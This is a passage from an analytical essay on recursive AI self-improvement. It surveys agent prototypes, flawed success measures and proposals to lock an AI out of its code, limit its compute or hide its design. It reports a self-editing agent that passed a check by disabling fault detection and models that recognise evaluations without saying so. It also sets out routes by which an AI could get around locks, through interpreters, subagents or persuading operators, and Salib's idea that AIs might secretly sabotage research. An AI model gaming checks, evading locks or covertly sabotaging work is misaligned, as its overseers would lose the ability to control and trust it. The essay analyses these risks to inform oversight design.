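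The model thought of and wrote every change, but its weights stayed the same throughout and only the scaffold improved. Zhang and colleagues could also separate the scaffold from the model. When they put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the original scaffold, it solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 59.5 per cent in the evolved scaffold.

The researchers acknowledge that newer models need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, so an ability that depends on the scaffold one year may be in the model's weights the next.

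### Editing the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the fact that an agent uses much the same skill to pass programming tests as to rewrite itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. People wrote the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change, and the agents could not alter it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved this step into the editable program. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The model's weights, the tasks and the tests remain fixed, and so does the rule for choosing parents, except in some preliminary experiments.

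On Polyglot, hyperagents went from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as large a gain as the earlier system's. They were more useful on other tasks. In designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. In predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, their accuracy rose from zero to 71 per cent, but the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks by hand did nearly as well, and the differences were not statistically significant. Self-editing had mostly replaced this manual adaptation.

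The meta agents also added features that might help with any task, including a record of scores from earlier rounds and a memory for notes on what had gone wrong. To test whether these additions made them better improvers, Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, then gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Starting from the same simple task agent, the original meta agent had a median score of zero, while the experienced ones reached 0.62.

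Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this kind of comparison a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver are applied to the same starting system, with the same budget, to see which produces the better successor. They consider it the proper evidence for a claim that the improvement process has itself improved. Of the 26 studies they found making that claim, only 4 ran such a test.

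The result for hyperagents is therefore better evidence than usual, but the jump from zero to 0.62 overstates the improvement. The starting agent again failed because of its answer format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. When the researchers allowed self-editing and ran the process for 200 rounds, the hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience gave them a faster start, but it is unclear whether it helped in any other way. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established that the improvement accelerates itself.

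A hyperagent has no fixed boundary between the part that does tasks and the part that makes improvements, since either may end up anywhere in the editable program. The program as a whole still has a clear boundary, because the model and the tests are outside it.

### Weights, training and chips

Systems that change weights are older. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about, changed its own weights. People had designed its learning algorithm, which stayed fixed, and the rules of Go determined which version was better. The improving part was an ordinary training program. If the developers had stopped running that program, AlphaGo Zero would have kept its skill at Go but stopped improving.

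Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, let AI agents decide how to train an NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights to solve logic puzzles. The agents worked on post-training, the later stage that adapts a general model to particular kinds of task. In each round, eight identical coding agents started with the same training software. One ran it unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training settings. Another agent summarised the results, and a planning agent rewrote the plan for the next round.

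People set the starting model, the evaluation code and a list of standing rules, which the planning agent could read but not edit. Nobody intervened during the four rounds that followed, which took several weeks. The model's score on a public competition leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries.

This process automates a considerable amount of work, but it is hardly recursive. Every round started from the same model, and separate coding agents trained it. Only the plan and a record of findings carried over, so a model that had become better at solving puzzles contributed nothing to the next round. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they are far from showing that recursive self-improvement is solved. They also ran the process on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results to compare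 with.

AI agents also edit training code and architecture, mostly on small models. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a short program in which an agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's errors decrease. The time limit and the measure of error stay fixed. Shi and colleagues point out that such experiments are easy to repeat because each costs little. With a model of 30 billion weights, every repetition is a long and expensive training run, so it is much harder to average out chance variation in the scores.

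For chips, the self-improvement loop is still mostly a plan. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms by repeatedly rewriting and testing them, has worked on hardware-level code and found a faster way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing. A start-up called Ricursive Intelligence intends to have AI design the chips that run later AI. But a factory has to make a new chip before it can be used, so the loop also depends on many people and machines that aren't normally considered part of an AI.

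### The judge of improvement

All the working systems described above depend on a measure of success that people chose, and they keep whatever changes raise that score. Some changes raise it by improving the system, and others by exploiting a weakness in the test. A program that receives only the score cannot distinguish the two, and if the exploits are easier to find, it may well find them first.

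In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they avoided a particular fault. One agent reduced the fault and earned 1.67 points out of 2. Another got the full 2 points without fixing the fault, because one of its changes stopped the test from detecting it. Without human intervention, selection would have favored the second agent. The researchers also found that agents interfered with detection more often when they could see the checking code.

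Chen and colleagues report that other teams have had similar trouble. In one experiment, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not improve. In another, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

A measure can also fail without tampering. A-Evolve-Training had both the competition's leaderboard and an internal test that its agents could run as often as they liked.

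| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents greatly improved their results on one type of puzzle in the internal test, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The planning agent then stopped aiming for higher internal scores and looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal score somewhat. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, since the system had changed what it counted as evidence.

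That is partly right, but the standing rules already required the planning agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. People had anticipated the problem and supplied a measure that the agents could influence only by doing better. The leaderboard was also not fully independent, because the planning agent used its results after every round. The final step from 0.85 to 0.86 is small, and Shi and colleagues ran the whole campaign only once.

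A new version of an agent can also appear better by chance. Suppose 80 new versions are all as good as the old one, with an even chance of solving any given task, and each attempts 200 tasks. The best of them will typically score about 58 or 59 per cent through luck alone, so a process that keeps the winner will record an improvement where there was none. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 per cent is much too large to explain this way, but many claims of progress are smaller. The usual remedies are to test the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it and to repeat the whole process. Chen and colleagues found that, of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 60 per cent tested the winner on such tasks, and 22 per cent independently tested the results of two or more full reruns.

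The AI could also improve the test. *EvoTrainer* (2026) goes partway, describing a system that trains a model and also revises the diagnostics that guide the training. On a coding benchmark, it scored 4.39 points higher than a training method designed by people. Tests will eventually need some revision, because a system that gets everything right on a fixed test can learn nothing more from it. But if an AI can freely rewrite the standard for its own success, a rising score becomes weak evidence of improvement. The Gödel machine avoids this problem by requiring that any change to the standard be justified under the old one, which works only where proofs are available.

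Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation of hyperagents fixed partly for safety, but acknowledged that this limits how far the system can modify itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests including a part that the AI cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. So the part worth protecting from a self-improving AI is the part that judges the improvements, not the part that makes them. AlphaGo Zero had an ideal test, because winning at Go was its whole aim. Nobody has an equally good test for general intelligence, let alone for whether an AI has the goals its makers intended.

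### Five levels of autonomy

A September 2026 preprint by Duan and colleagues, a group of 35 Chinese researchers, instead grades AI systems by how much of the improving they do for themselves. Its five levels run from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement itself, according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026). Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that people still do most of the directing at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels are better able to find their own weaknesses. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, also discusses limits on computing and unsolved safety problems, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026).

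The scheme helps identify overstated claims of self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes a system that improves a robot's stored skills while its model stays frozen, and places it at the first three levels without claiming the fifth. But some systems do not fit neatly on a single scale. Hyperagents edit their own method of improvement, which sounds like the top level, but their model is frozen and people chose their tasks. A-Evolve-Training ran for weeks without human help and retrained a large model, but could not change its own standing rules. It is hard to say which is more advanced, because Hyperagents had more freedom over their method, while A-Evolve-Training had more powerful components to change, including the model itself.

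Several researchers, including Bentley, whom Live Science quotes on the preprint, doubt that experiments like these lead to full recursive self-improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that attempts to have AI train better AI, including Karpathy's, have brought minor improvements but no great creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, replies that the companies are now much closer to such leaps, citing Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is led by AI.

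Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), gives more specific reasons. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, whereas a truly self-improving system would work out the steps itself from only a general goal. AI also still judges its own work badly, so programmers have to check what it writes.

The first reason is no longer quite true of the prototypes. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine chose their own next feature, and a hyperagent may change any part of its program. But people still chose the goal and the boundaries, which were narrow. The second reason is stronger, because this is often where the experiments went wrong. Thickstun's point also holds for now, since a good programmer would recognise most of the features these systems invented. A more capable model in the same scaffold might still do better, and the prototypes have mostly used models that companies have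 since surpassed.

### Prototypes and laboratories

In a prototype with a frozen model and an editable scaffold, researchers can test which part the improvement depends on by preventing changes to that part. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have stopped improving at once if its scaffold had been read-only. It never had access to the model's weights, so denying it that access would have made no difference.

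The same test gives a much less definite answer when applied to a company. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax uses its model M2.7 to develop its own models. Researchers set goals, discuss experiments with the agent and review the results. The agent reads logs, finds faults, corrects code and adjusts training runs, which the company estimates is 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work. An internal version of M2.7 wrote all the code for the agent's workspace. M2.7 also spent 100 rounds improving a programming scaffold without help.

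If MiniMax wanted to lock up the part that does the improving, freezing the scaffold would stop one kind of improvement but leave the training runs going. Barring the model from its own weights would have little effect, as with any model that writes training code. Removing the agents would slow the work, but the researchers would carry on as they did before. Anthropic says its staff went from writing code themselves to copying snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that edit whole files. No separate self-improving component appeared during that change.

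Some recent theory considers the whole organisation rather than the machine alone. Like Yampolskiy's account of mixed teams, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as part of the loop, along with AI agents, automatic tests and computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research system, in which the strength of the feedback depends on how much of each gain in capability survives the development process and how long that gain takes to speed up research. Both depend on more than the AI, so a slow approval process would weaken the feedback even if the AI were unchanged.

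*From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that a group of AIs can improve by dividing the work and specialising. The group might then become much better at research even though every agent kept the same weights and code, so an engineer who inspected the agents one at a time would not find the improvement.

The ability to improve AI is spread across models, scaffolds, training code and staff, and much of it is the same general skill at programming and research that makes the models worth selling. A company can remove an agent's permission to edit a file without much loss, but removing the skill that makes the edits useful would be far harder to do while keeping a model that customers want. The company can still identify who approves a training run and which tests a new model has to pass, and it could halt the process at those points.

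## Locking an AI out of its own code

Operating systems have long been able to stop a program from changing its own files, so a company could lock an AI out of its code and weights with existing technology. The standard argument that this would achieve little comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the American computer scientist Omohundro (2008). He considers almost the same proposal, which is to lock up the hardware and not tell the system how to reach its own machine code.

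The argument is that a system pursuing a goal will usually achieve more of it by getting better at reasoning or learning, so it will treat any barrier to such improvement as a problem to solve. It can also get much of the benefit without editing its own code, for example by building another system. The barrier therefore either fails or starts what Omohundro calls an arms race, in which the system's makers add a new measure each time it finds a way around the last one.

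A chess program that would win more games with a faster search has a reason to get past a lock that stops it from changing its code, even if it doesn't resent the lock. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

### An external lock and a built-in revulsion

An AI's runtime, the software that executes its instructions, could be designed to stop the AI from changing its own machine code. Omohundro suggests that the AI might then study the runtime and alter that instead. If it could not do this through software, it would have a reason to convince or trick a human operator into making the change. It is hard to avoid having such an operator, because a company that wants to update its own AI must leave somebody able to bypass the restriction.

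Omohundro's argument is more persuasive about what a capable system would try than about whether it would succeed. He says that a system will go to great lengths if the payoff is great enough, so even a breakable lock might hold if breaking it isn't worth the effort to the AI.

The gain from changing its own code depends heavily on how much work the AI has left. Suppose a change would double its speed but takes six hours to make, including the time spent getting past the lock. An AI with ten hours of work left would spend six hours to save five, so it would do better to leave the lock alone. With a thousand hours of work left, it would save 500. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, assumes a system with an open-ended future, for which a better algorithm means better performance forever. A model that handles one request and then stops has much less to gain,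 though companies also run agents on projects that last for hours or weeks.

Omohundro also considers building an AI that does not want to improve itself, for instance by giving it a "revulsion" to changing its machine code. This internal restraint looks stronger than a lock, because the AI would have no wish to remove it. Omohundro says that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification, and the revulsion would be part of those goals.

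Deciding what the revulsion should cover is difficult. An AI that is averse to editing its machine code still has other goals that better methods would serve, so it has a reason to look for ways to get those methods without editing the code. The designers could extend the revulsion to building other AIs, then to writing programs, then to asking anyone else to write them, but this would soon keep the AI from doing ordinary work. An aversion to anything that might improve its future performance would even keep it from taking notes.

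According to the paper, an AI can get around internal restrictions unless they are extremely carefully formulated, which leaves designers some hope. Omohundro is more pessimistic in the talk, where he calls trying to keep such systems from improving themselves a hopeless task. He recommends accepting that they will do it and making sure they behave well. He compares self-improvement to a force of nature and mentions that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. The size of that industry is hardly evidence that nothing could stop a machine from improving itself.

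An AI may also get past a safeguard without any drive to do so. Selection for high scores is enough to explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated its own test. Omohundro's conclusion about barriers may therefore hold for some systems that do not fit his description of a goal-seeking agent.

### Improvement without self-modification

Omohundro lists several substitutes for editing one's own code. An AI might build a separate, improved system. It might put new algorithms into external "assistants" and call on them for certain computations, or hire an outside agency. Or it might write an interpreter, a program that reads instructions stored as ordinary data and carries them out. The AI could then write a new way of reasoning in those instructions and keep revising it without changing its own machine code.

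Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in a short LessWrong post, *Self-improvement without self-modification* (2015), that preventing an AI from modifying itself is not an effective safety measure. The simplest way around the restriction is for the AI to create a subagent, another AI that works for it, and transfer resources to it. But the original AI could also stay unchanged and in charge while it reorganises the process around itself to work better as a whole. A manager can similarly improve her office without becoming any cleverer herself, by hiring better staff and changing which reports reach her desk.

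Humans have long improved their own abilities by building tools. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that people can't modify their own brain functions. But people pursue goals flexibly and don't always think the way they would like to, so they made calculators out of objects in their environment. A person with a calculator can do arithmetic that no unaided person could do in the same time, even though their neurons work as they did before.

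The calculator example supports Armstrong's argument but also suggests a limit. A calculator makes its owner much better at arithmetic but only slightly better at inventing the next device. Writing, mathematics and computers have helped invention far more, but human progress is still only weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense because the same brain does the inventing. A locked AI that could only build tools would be in a similar position. It would still rely on its original weights to choose which tools to build and how to use them, and progress would probably slow once those choices became the weakest part of the process.

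Locking an AI out of its own code doesn't restrict any successor it builds, because the successor has new weights. So lockout can do little more than slow the AI down unless its makers also stop it from building successors.

Whether running a new method on an interpreter counts as self-modification depends partly on the definition. One participant in the forum discussion *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* distinguishes two things that people tend to confuse: which layer of a machine an improving process can reach (from source code down through machine code and logic gates to physics), and how complex an improvement it can make there. A lock closes off one layer, but an interpreter adds another on top, where the AI can still make complex improvements.

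The same problem arises when the lock is in the hardware. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware that would block recursive self-improvement by stopping a model from adding new executable code or rewriting the code it has. But a processor treats the instructions that an interpreter reads as data, so a ban on new executable code does not cover them. To close this route, makers would also have to control what the model could store and how long it could run.

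### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Omohundro assumes that an AI will want to improve itself, but he expects it to study itself closely and analyse each change first, because a wrong change to its goals would make its future self act against its present goals from then on. Once it is confident about an improvement, such as a more efficient algorithm or a better way of learning, he expects it to work hard to make that improvement.

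*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. It concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees what a change to itself would do and judges the outcome by its present goals. An agent that judged the future by whatever goals it would have by then might adopt a goal that was easier to satisfy. An agent that did not foresee the effects of a change could alter its goals by accident.

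In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, University of Houston law professor Salib (2024) goes further than Omohundro and argues that a careful AI would usually decline to improve itself. He builds a full argument from Good's worry that a selfish machine would not design its replacement. He credits the economist Joshua Gans with an earlier version, which assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower models specialised in gaining power, and that it could not solve alignment. Salib's argument does not depend on either assumption.

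Salib starts from the standard case that advanced AI endangers people. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, and it would be hard to align. Resources and self-preservation will help it achieve whatever goal it has, so it has reason to seek both at people's expense. If a smarter AI is dangerous to the humans who build it for these reasons, Salib argues, it is just as dangerous to an AI that builds it. He allows readers to treat words such as "fear" as metaphors, since a system that pursues goals will act as if it had fears.

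Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a better one. If the first AI's objective rewards it only for clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that objective will be rewarded only for its own clips. The two would then compete for the same metal, and the successor would be the stronger competitor.

The AI might try to avoid this by having both systems serve one shared objective. Salib thinks this would fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only accompanied reward during training. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment with more chests than keys. They then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, where it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The paper clip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal into clips,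 and a successor trained on the same objective might discover casting and learn to value that instead. The successor would be an improvement by its human designers' measure, because it would make more clips, but it would be a disaster for an AI that cares about bending.

The AI couldn't easily copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. It could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. But if its goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy would be a rival. A large group of agents can also behave in ways that none of its members intended. Salib concedes that faster hardware would be a less risky improvement, but it might require something as large as a chip factory, which people would have a fair chance of noticing.

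Salib thinks whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align a more capable system with its own goals. He considers all six possible orders and gives each an initial rating for its danger to humanity.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Initial danger |
|---|---|---|
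| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

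Salib expects AIs to gain easier abilities before harder ones, and so considers "recognise, improve, align" by far the most likely order. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs to know a great deal about machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. Human abilities fit this ranking, since most people can understand the danger, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

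He adds that most of the other orders would be less dangerous than they look if they were likely. For example, if AIs could usually solve alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be the easier problem. In that case, humans should solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI.

Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. People and AIs would then be working on alignment from similar starting points, and people might solve it first.

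Competition could still force AIs to improve themselves, much as it pushes companies and countries to develop AI they consider dangerous. Salib thinks AIs would coordinate to avoid this better than people do, because they could show one another their code or predict the choices of exact copies of themselves, and because there would be very few of them at first. They might also try to stop humans from building better AI by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or producing false results that lead researchers to a dead end.

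Salib suggests that AI models might save humanity from itself by secretly sabotaging research to prevent a better successor. A company that wants to control its AI would be alarmed to discover this, because models that sabotage research in secret are already out of control, even if their interests coincide with ours on this point.

### Replies to Salib

Salib's argument is strongest against large changes, such as training a new model from scratch. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* calls these changes "revolutionary" and predicts that an AI would prefer "evolutionary" ones. Adding hardware or connecting a new module leaves most of a system unchanged, so the system has less reason to worry about its goals. The paper lists around 30 sublevels at which an AI might improve, with diminishing returns at each, and suggests that the gains could multiply. If each of 30 changes made an AI 10 per cent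 more capable and the gains multiplied, it would end up about 17 times as capable.

Small risks also add up over many changes. If each change had a 99 per cent chance of leaving the AI's goals intact, 30 changes would leave them intact only about 74 per cent of the time. A cautious AI might therefore stop partway, or make only changes that could hardly affect its goals, such as a faster way of doing the same calculation. But Salib's argument gives the AI no good reason to refuse such low-risk changes, and they may improve it enough to matter.

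The AI might also solve the alignment problem for itself. Salib allows for this, but he thinks the problem is about as hard for an AI as for people, and his reassurance depends heavily on that. He may be wrong, because an AI that trains a network much like itself starts with a mind closer to the one it wants than any human programmer does. It can also judge thousands of the successor's answers by its own standards without getting tired. The successor could still give the right answers in training and have learned a different goal, but an AI might align its successor to itself while the human problem remained unsolved. Whether it could also prove that its goals had survived is a separate question, which belongs with proposals for approving self-improvement step by step.

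An AI might not need to fully solve alignment before building a successor. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of its goal alone, while a successor would achieve 10 units if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is then worth the risk if the chance of a shared goal is above 10 per cent. If the AI also expects a 50 per cent chance that its makers will replace it with an unrelated model, carrying on alone is worth only half a unit, and the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Salib argues that AIs have reason to obstruct human research because people stop running obsolete models. That could equally be a reason for an AI to build its own replacement before somebody else does. An AI with a goal modest enough to achieve alone would have less reason to take the risk.

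The most important reply for current systems is that people may order the improvement regardless of what the AI prefers. Salib accepts that humans could waste the plateau by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. His argument also excludes tool-like systems that are unaware of their own goals, though people might use those to improve AI. Companies are already moving in this direction. Anthropic says its agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and that future agents may be able to build and train models themselves.

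In 2024, Salib judged that GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine learning research. Models now do a substantial part of that research at some companies, and they show no sign of a general reluctance to help make their successors. Salib could still be right, because these models may lack the kind of goals he has in mind or may not yet be able to improve AI on their own. But a company that found its model reluctant to work on the next one would probably treat this as a fault and train it away. Salib's plateau would occur only if the reluctance survived that training or escaped notice.

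If Salib is right about an AI, locking it out of its own code is largely unnecessary, because it would not use the access. If its makers want the improvement, they will remove the lock themselves. Lockout matters most when an AI has a use for an improvement that its makers don't want it to have. It then becomes important how much effort and resources the substitutes take.

### What the substitutes cost

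Omohundro describes the ways around a restriction as endless, but they all require resources. An AI needs computing power to run an interpreter or an assistant, permission to run programs at all, and time to write and test them. Outside help usually costs money as well.

An interpreter is slow because it has to read and decode every instruction before carrying it out. Suppose a locked AI invents a method that needs only a tenth as many steps as its built-in one, but has to run it through an interpreter that makes each step take 50 times as long. The new method then takes five times as long as the old one. The AI gains speed only if a new method cuts the number of steps by a larger factor than the interpreter slows each one down.

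Some methods save more steps as the problem grows. An AI might look for duplicates in a list of n items by comparing every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. Sorting the list first would put duplicates next to each other and reduce the work to about n × log₂ n steps. If the sorting method has to run in the same interpreter, which makes each step 50 times as slow, whether it saves time depends on the length of the list.

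| Items in the list | Built-in method, in steps | Sorting, in steps | Sorting through the interpreter, in equivalent steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | about 660 | about 33,000 | 3.3 times as slow |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 500,000 | twice as fast |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 1 billion | 1,000 times as fast |

The two methods take the same time on a list of about 440 items. On shorter lists, the lock denies the AI a better method, because the only way it can use that method makes it slower than the other one. On a list of a million items, the slowdown hardly matters.

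The AI could avoid most of the slowdown by compiling the new method into machine code and running it as a separate program. This doesn't change the AI's own code, but it requires permission to run new programs. Coding agents normally have that permission because they would be of little use without it.

For a neural network, some substitutes for changing its own weights take far more computation than others. A language model can do long division by following a written procedure, but it uses a large share of its weights to produce each piece of text. A short program does the same division with a tiny fraction of the computation. So for any task that a programmer could write down as a procedure, a tool takes little computation and is usually better than a change to the weights. But nobody can write a short program that is generally good at research. To improve that skill substantially, an AI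 would probably have to train a new network, because writing a program to run the network doesn't produce the improved weights.

Suppose an AI has an allowance of 1,000 chip-hours a month for its own projects, where a chip-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. Writing and testing a new tool takes 5 chip-hours, and training a more capable successor takes 100,000. The AI could make 200 tools a month, but training the successor would take more than eight years of its allowance. A ban on editing its own code would prevent neither, so a limit on resources may hold an AI back where such a ban does not. This fits Benthall's view that policy should concentrate on access to data and storage.

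A company can also make outside help less useful. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards in its model Claude Fable 5 that weaken the help it gives with some AI research. They alter the user's prompt, shift the network's internal activity or slightly adjust its weights, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The safeguards would make Fable 5 a worse assistant for any person or AI trying to build a better system, though they don't affect who can edit the model's code. Willison dislikes the secrecy and thinks the justification still sounds like science fiction. The secrecy also means that honest researchers can't tell when they are getting worse answers.

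Omohundro's argument also applies to resource limits, since an AI that could use more computing power has a reason to get it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) supports this claim with a mathematical model. The model divides a universe into regions, and an agent chooses the sequence of actions that leads to the final state it values most. Some actions need resources and some produce them. Extra resources can only widen the agent's choices, so it will tend to take them even from a region it cares nothing about, provided that taking them yields at least as many resources as it uses and the agent's goals give it no specific reason not to.

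The model does not show that an AI will want to improve its own reasoning, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that always finds the best available strategy. Such an agent has no reasoning left to improve, and no real system can match it. But if they are right about resources, an AI might try to get around a limit on its computing power as well as a lock on its code.

The allowance still has a practical advantage for the AI's makers. An AI can devise a better algorithm without using more computing power than usual, but training a large model takes a lot of electricity and occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a company that tracks its chips has a reasonable chance of noticing the training. However, the company would have to revise the allowance from time to time. If the AI in the example found a way to train its successor with a tenth of the computing, it would need to save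 for ten months instead of more than eight years under the same limit.

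## Hiding an AI's design from it

An AI that knows an efficient way to train a successor needs less of the resources its makers limit, so they might limit its knowledge as well as its computing power. How much this would hinder the AI depends on what they hide. "The design" could mean the AI's code, its weights, its architecture, the method used to train it, the general science of AI, or even the fact that it is an AI.

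### What there is to hide

Hiding source code does little if the AI can still run the program. In a benchmark called ProgramBench, a model is given a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and no tool for translating the program back into readable code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 passed 84 to 93 per cent of the hidden tests, depending on how many sessions it had. Many of the programs are well-known open-source projects, such as the database SQLite, so the model may have partly remembered them. Hiding a company's training code is more effective, because an AI without access to that code cannot watch it run.

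A network can use its weights without reading them, just as people can think without seeing their neurons. Makers can hide the weights by denying the AI access to the files, which is already part of lockout. The AI then can't copy itself or adjust its abilities directly. It loses little understanding of itself, because nobody can yet interpret a whole network from its weights. It can still find out what its weights do by setting itself problems and looking at the results, and it can experiment on smaller networks whose weights are public.

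A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed the architecture, size, training data or training methods of Mythos 5, so a model that learned from public text would find little there about its own construction. It could still guess a good deal, because almost every large language model is a version of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Outside researchers have also recovered some architectural details of commercial models just by querying them and analysing the answers.

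A company's most valuable secret is probably its training method. Anthropic calls its efficiency gains "compute multipliers". In a video for investors that Willison (2026) quotes, co-founder Tom Brown explains that a fourfold multiplier lets the company train a model with 25 units of computing instead of 100. An AI that didn't know the method would have to use all 100 units or rediscover it. The AI in the earlier example has 1,000 chip-hours a month, and its successor takes 100,000 to train. If that figure depends on one fourfold multiplier, an AI without it would need 33 years to accumulate enough chip-hours, instead of eight.

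An AI could infer something about its training from the results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which language models correctly described the behaviour displayed in their training examples. An AI might work out what its trainers wanted in this way, but it wouldn't discover the learning algorithm or the mixture of data they used.

Withholding the general science of AI would hinder self-improvement more, because an AI that had never heard of neural networks would have little to start from. But with a computer, some mathematics and enough time, it might rediscover parts of the subject by experiment, as people did.

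An AI that didn't know it was an AI would have no reason to look for its design, or to apply anything it read about AI to itself. But it would be very hard to hide the fact that it is an AI from a system the public uses, since any user could mention it. Models also pick up other facts about their situation from small clues. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognised evaluations at a significant rate, and did not always say so in its written reasoning.

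### Building a better AI without a blueprint

The main objection to hiding an AI's design from it is that the AI does not need to know that design to build a better AI. Human researchers have no blueprint of the brain, yet they have built machines that beat people at Go and write software. They took some ideas from neuroscience, including the artificial neuron, but made most of their progress by trying methods on other systems and keeping what worked. An AI could do the same. The coding agents in A-Evolve-Training improved an NVIDIA model without needing to know how their own networks were built.

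This objection is strongest when the AI builds a successor. An AI needs to know something about its own weights to edit them, but it can train a new network starting from a published design. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because people had no design of a working mind to start from. They took about seventy years to get from the first AI programs to today's language models, and such a design might have saved them much of that time. An AI that could read its own full design would start level with its makers.

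Hiding the design therefore delays the AI, which is the best argument for doing it. Suppose a company took 5,000 researcher-years to accumulate its know-how, and its AI has to recover all of it before going further. The table shows the delay for AI workforces equivalent to different numbers of human researchers, on the generous assumption that the work divides perfectly among them.

| AI workforce | Delay if it must rediscover everything | Delay if published research supplies 90 per cent |
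|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 20,000 | 3 months | 9 days |
| 200,000 | 9 days | about 1 day |

Secrecy might gain the makers months or years against an AI only slightly better than they are, but it would gain them only days against a far more capable one. Real delays would be longer, since researchers duplicate one another's work and experiments need chips, but the delay would still shrink as the AI improved. Secrecy is most useful early on, when the makers can still use the extra time.

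Hiding an AI's design from it may also make its attempts to build a successor easier to notice. An AI that knows how it was built can plan a successor in its own reasoning and then train it in a single run. Without that knowledge, it would need many failed experiments first, and its makers can count the chips those experiments use.

### Secret designs and scrambled programs

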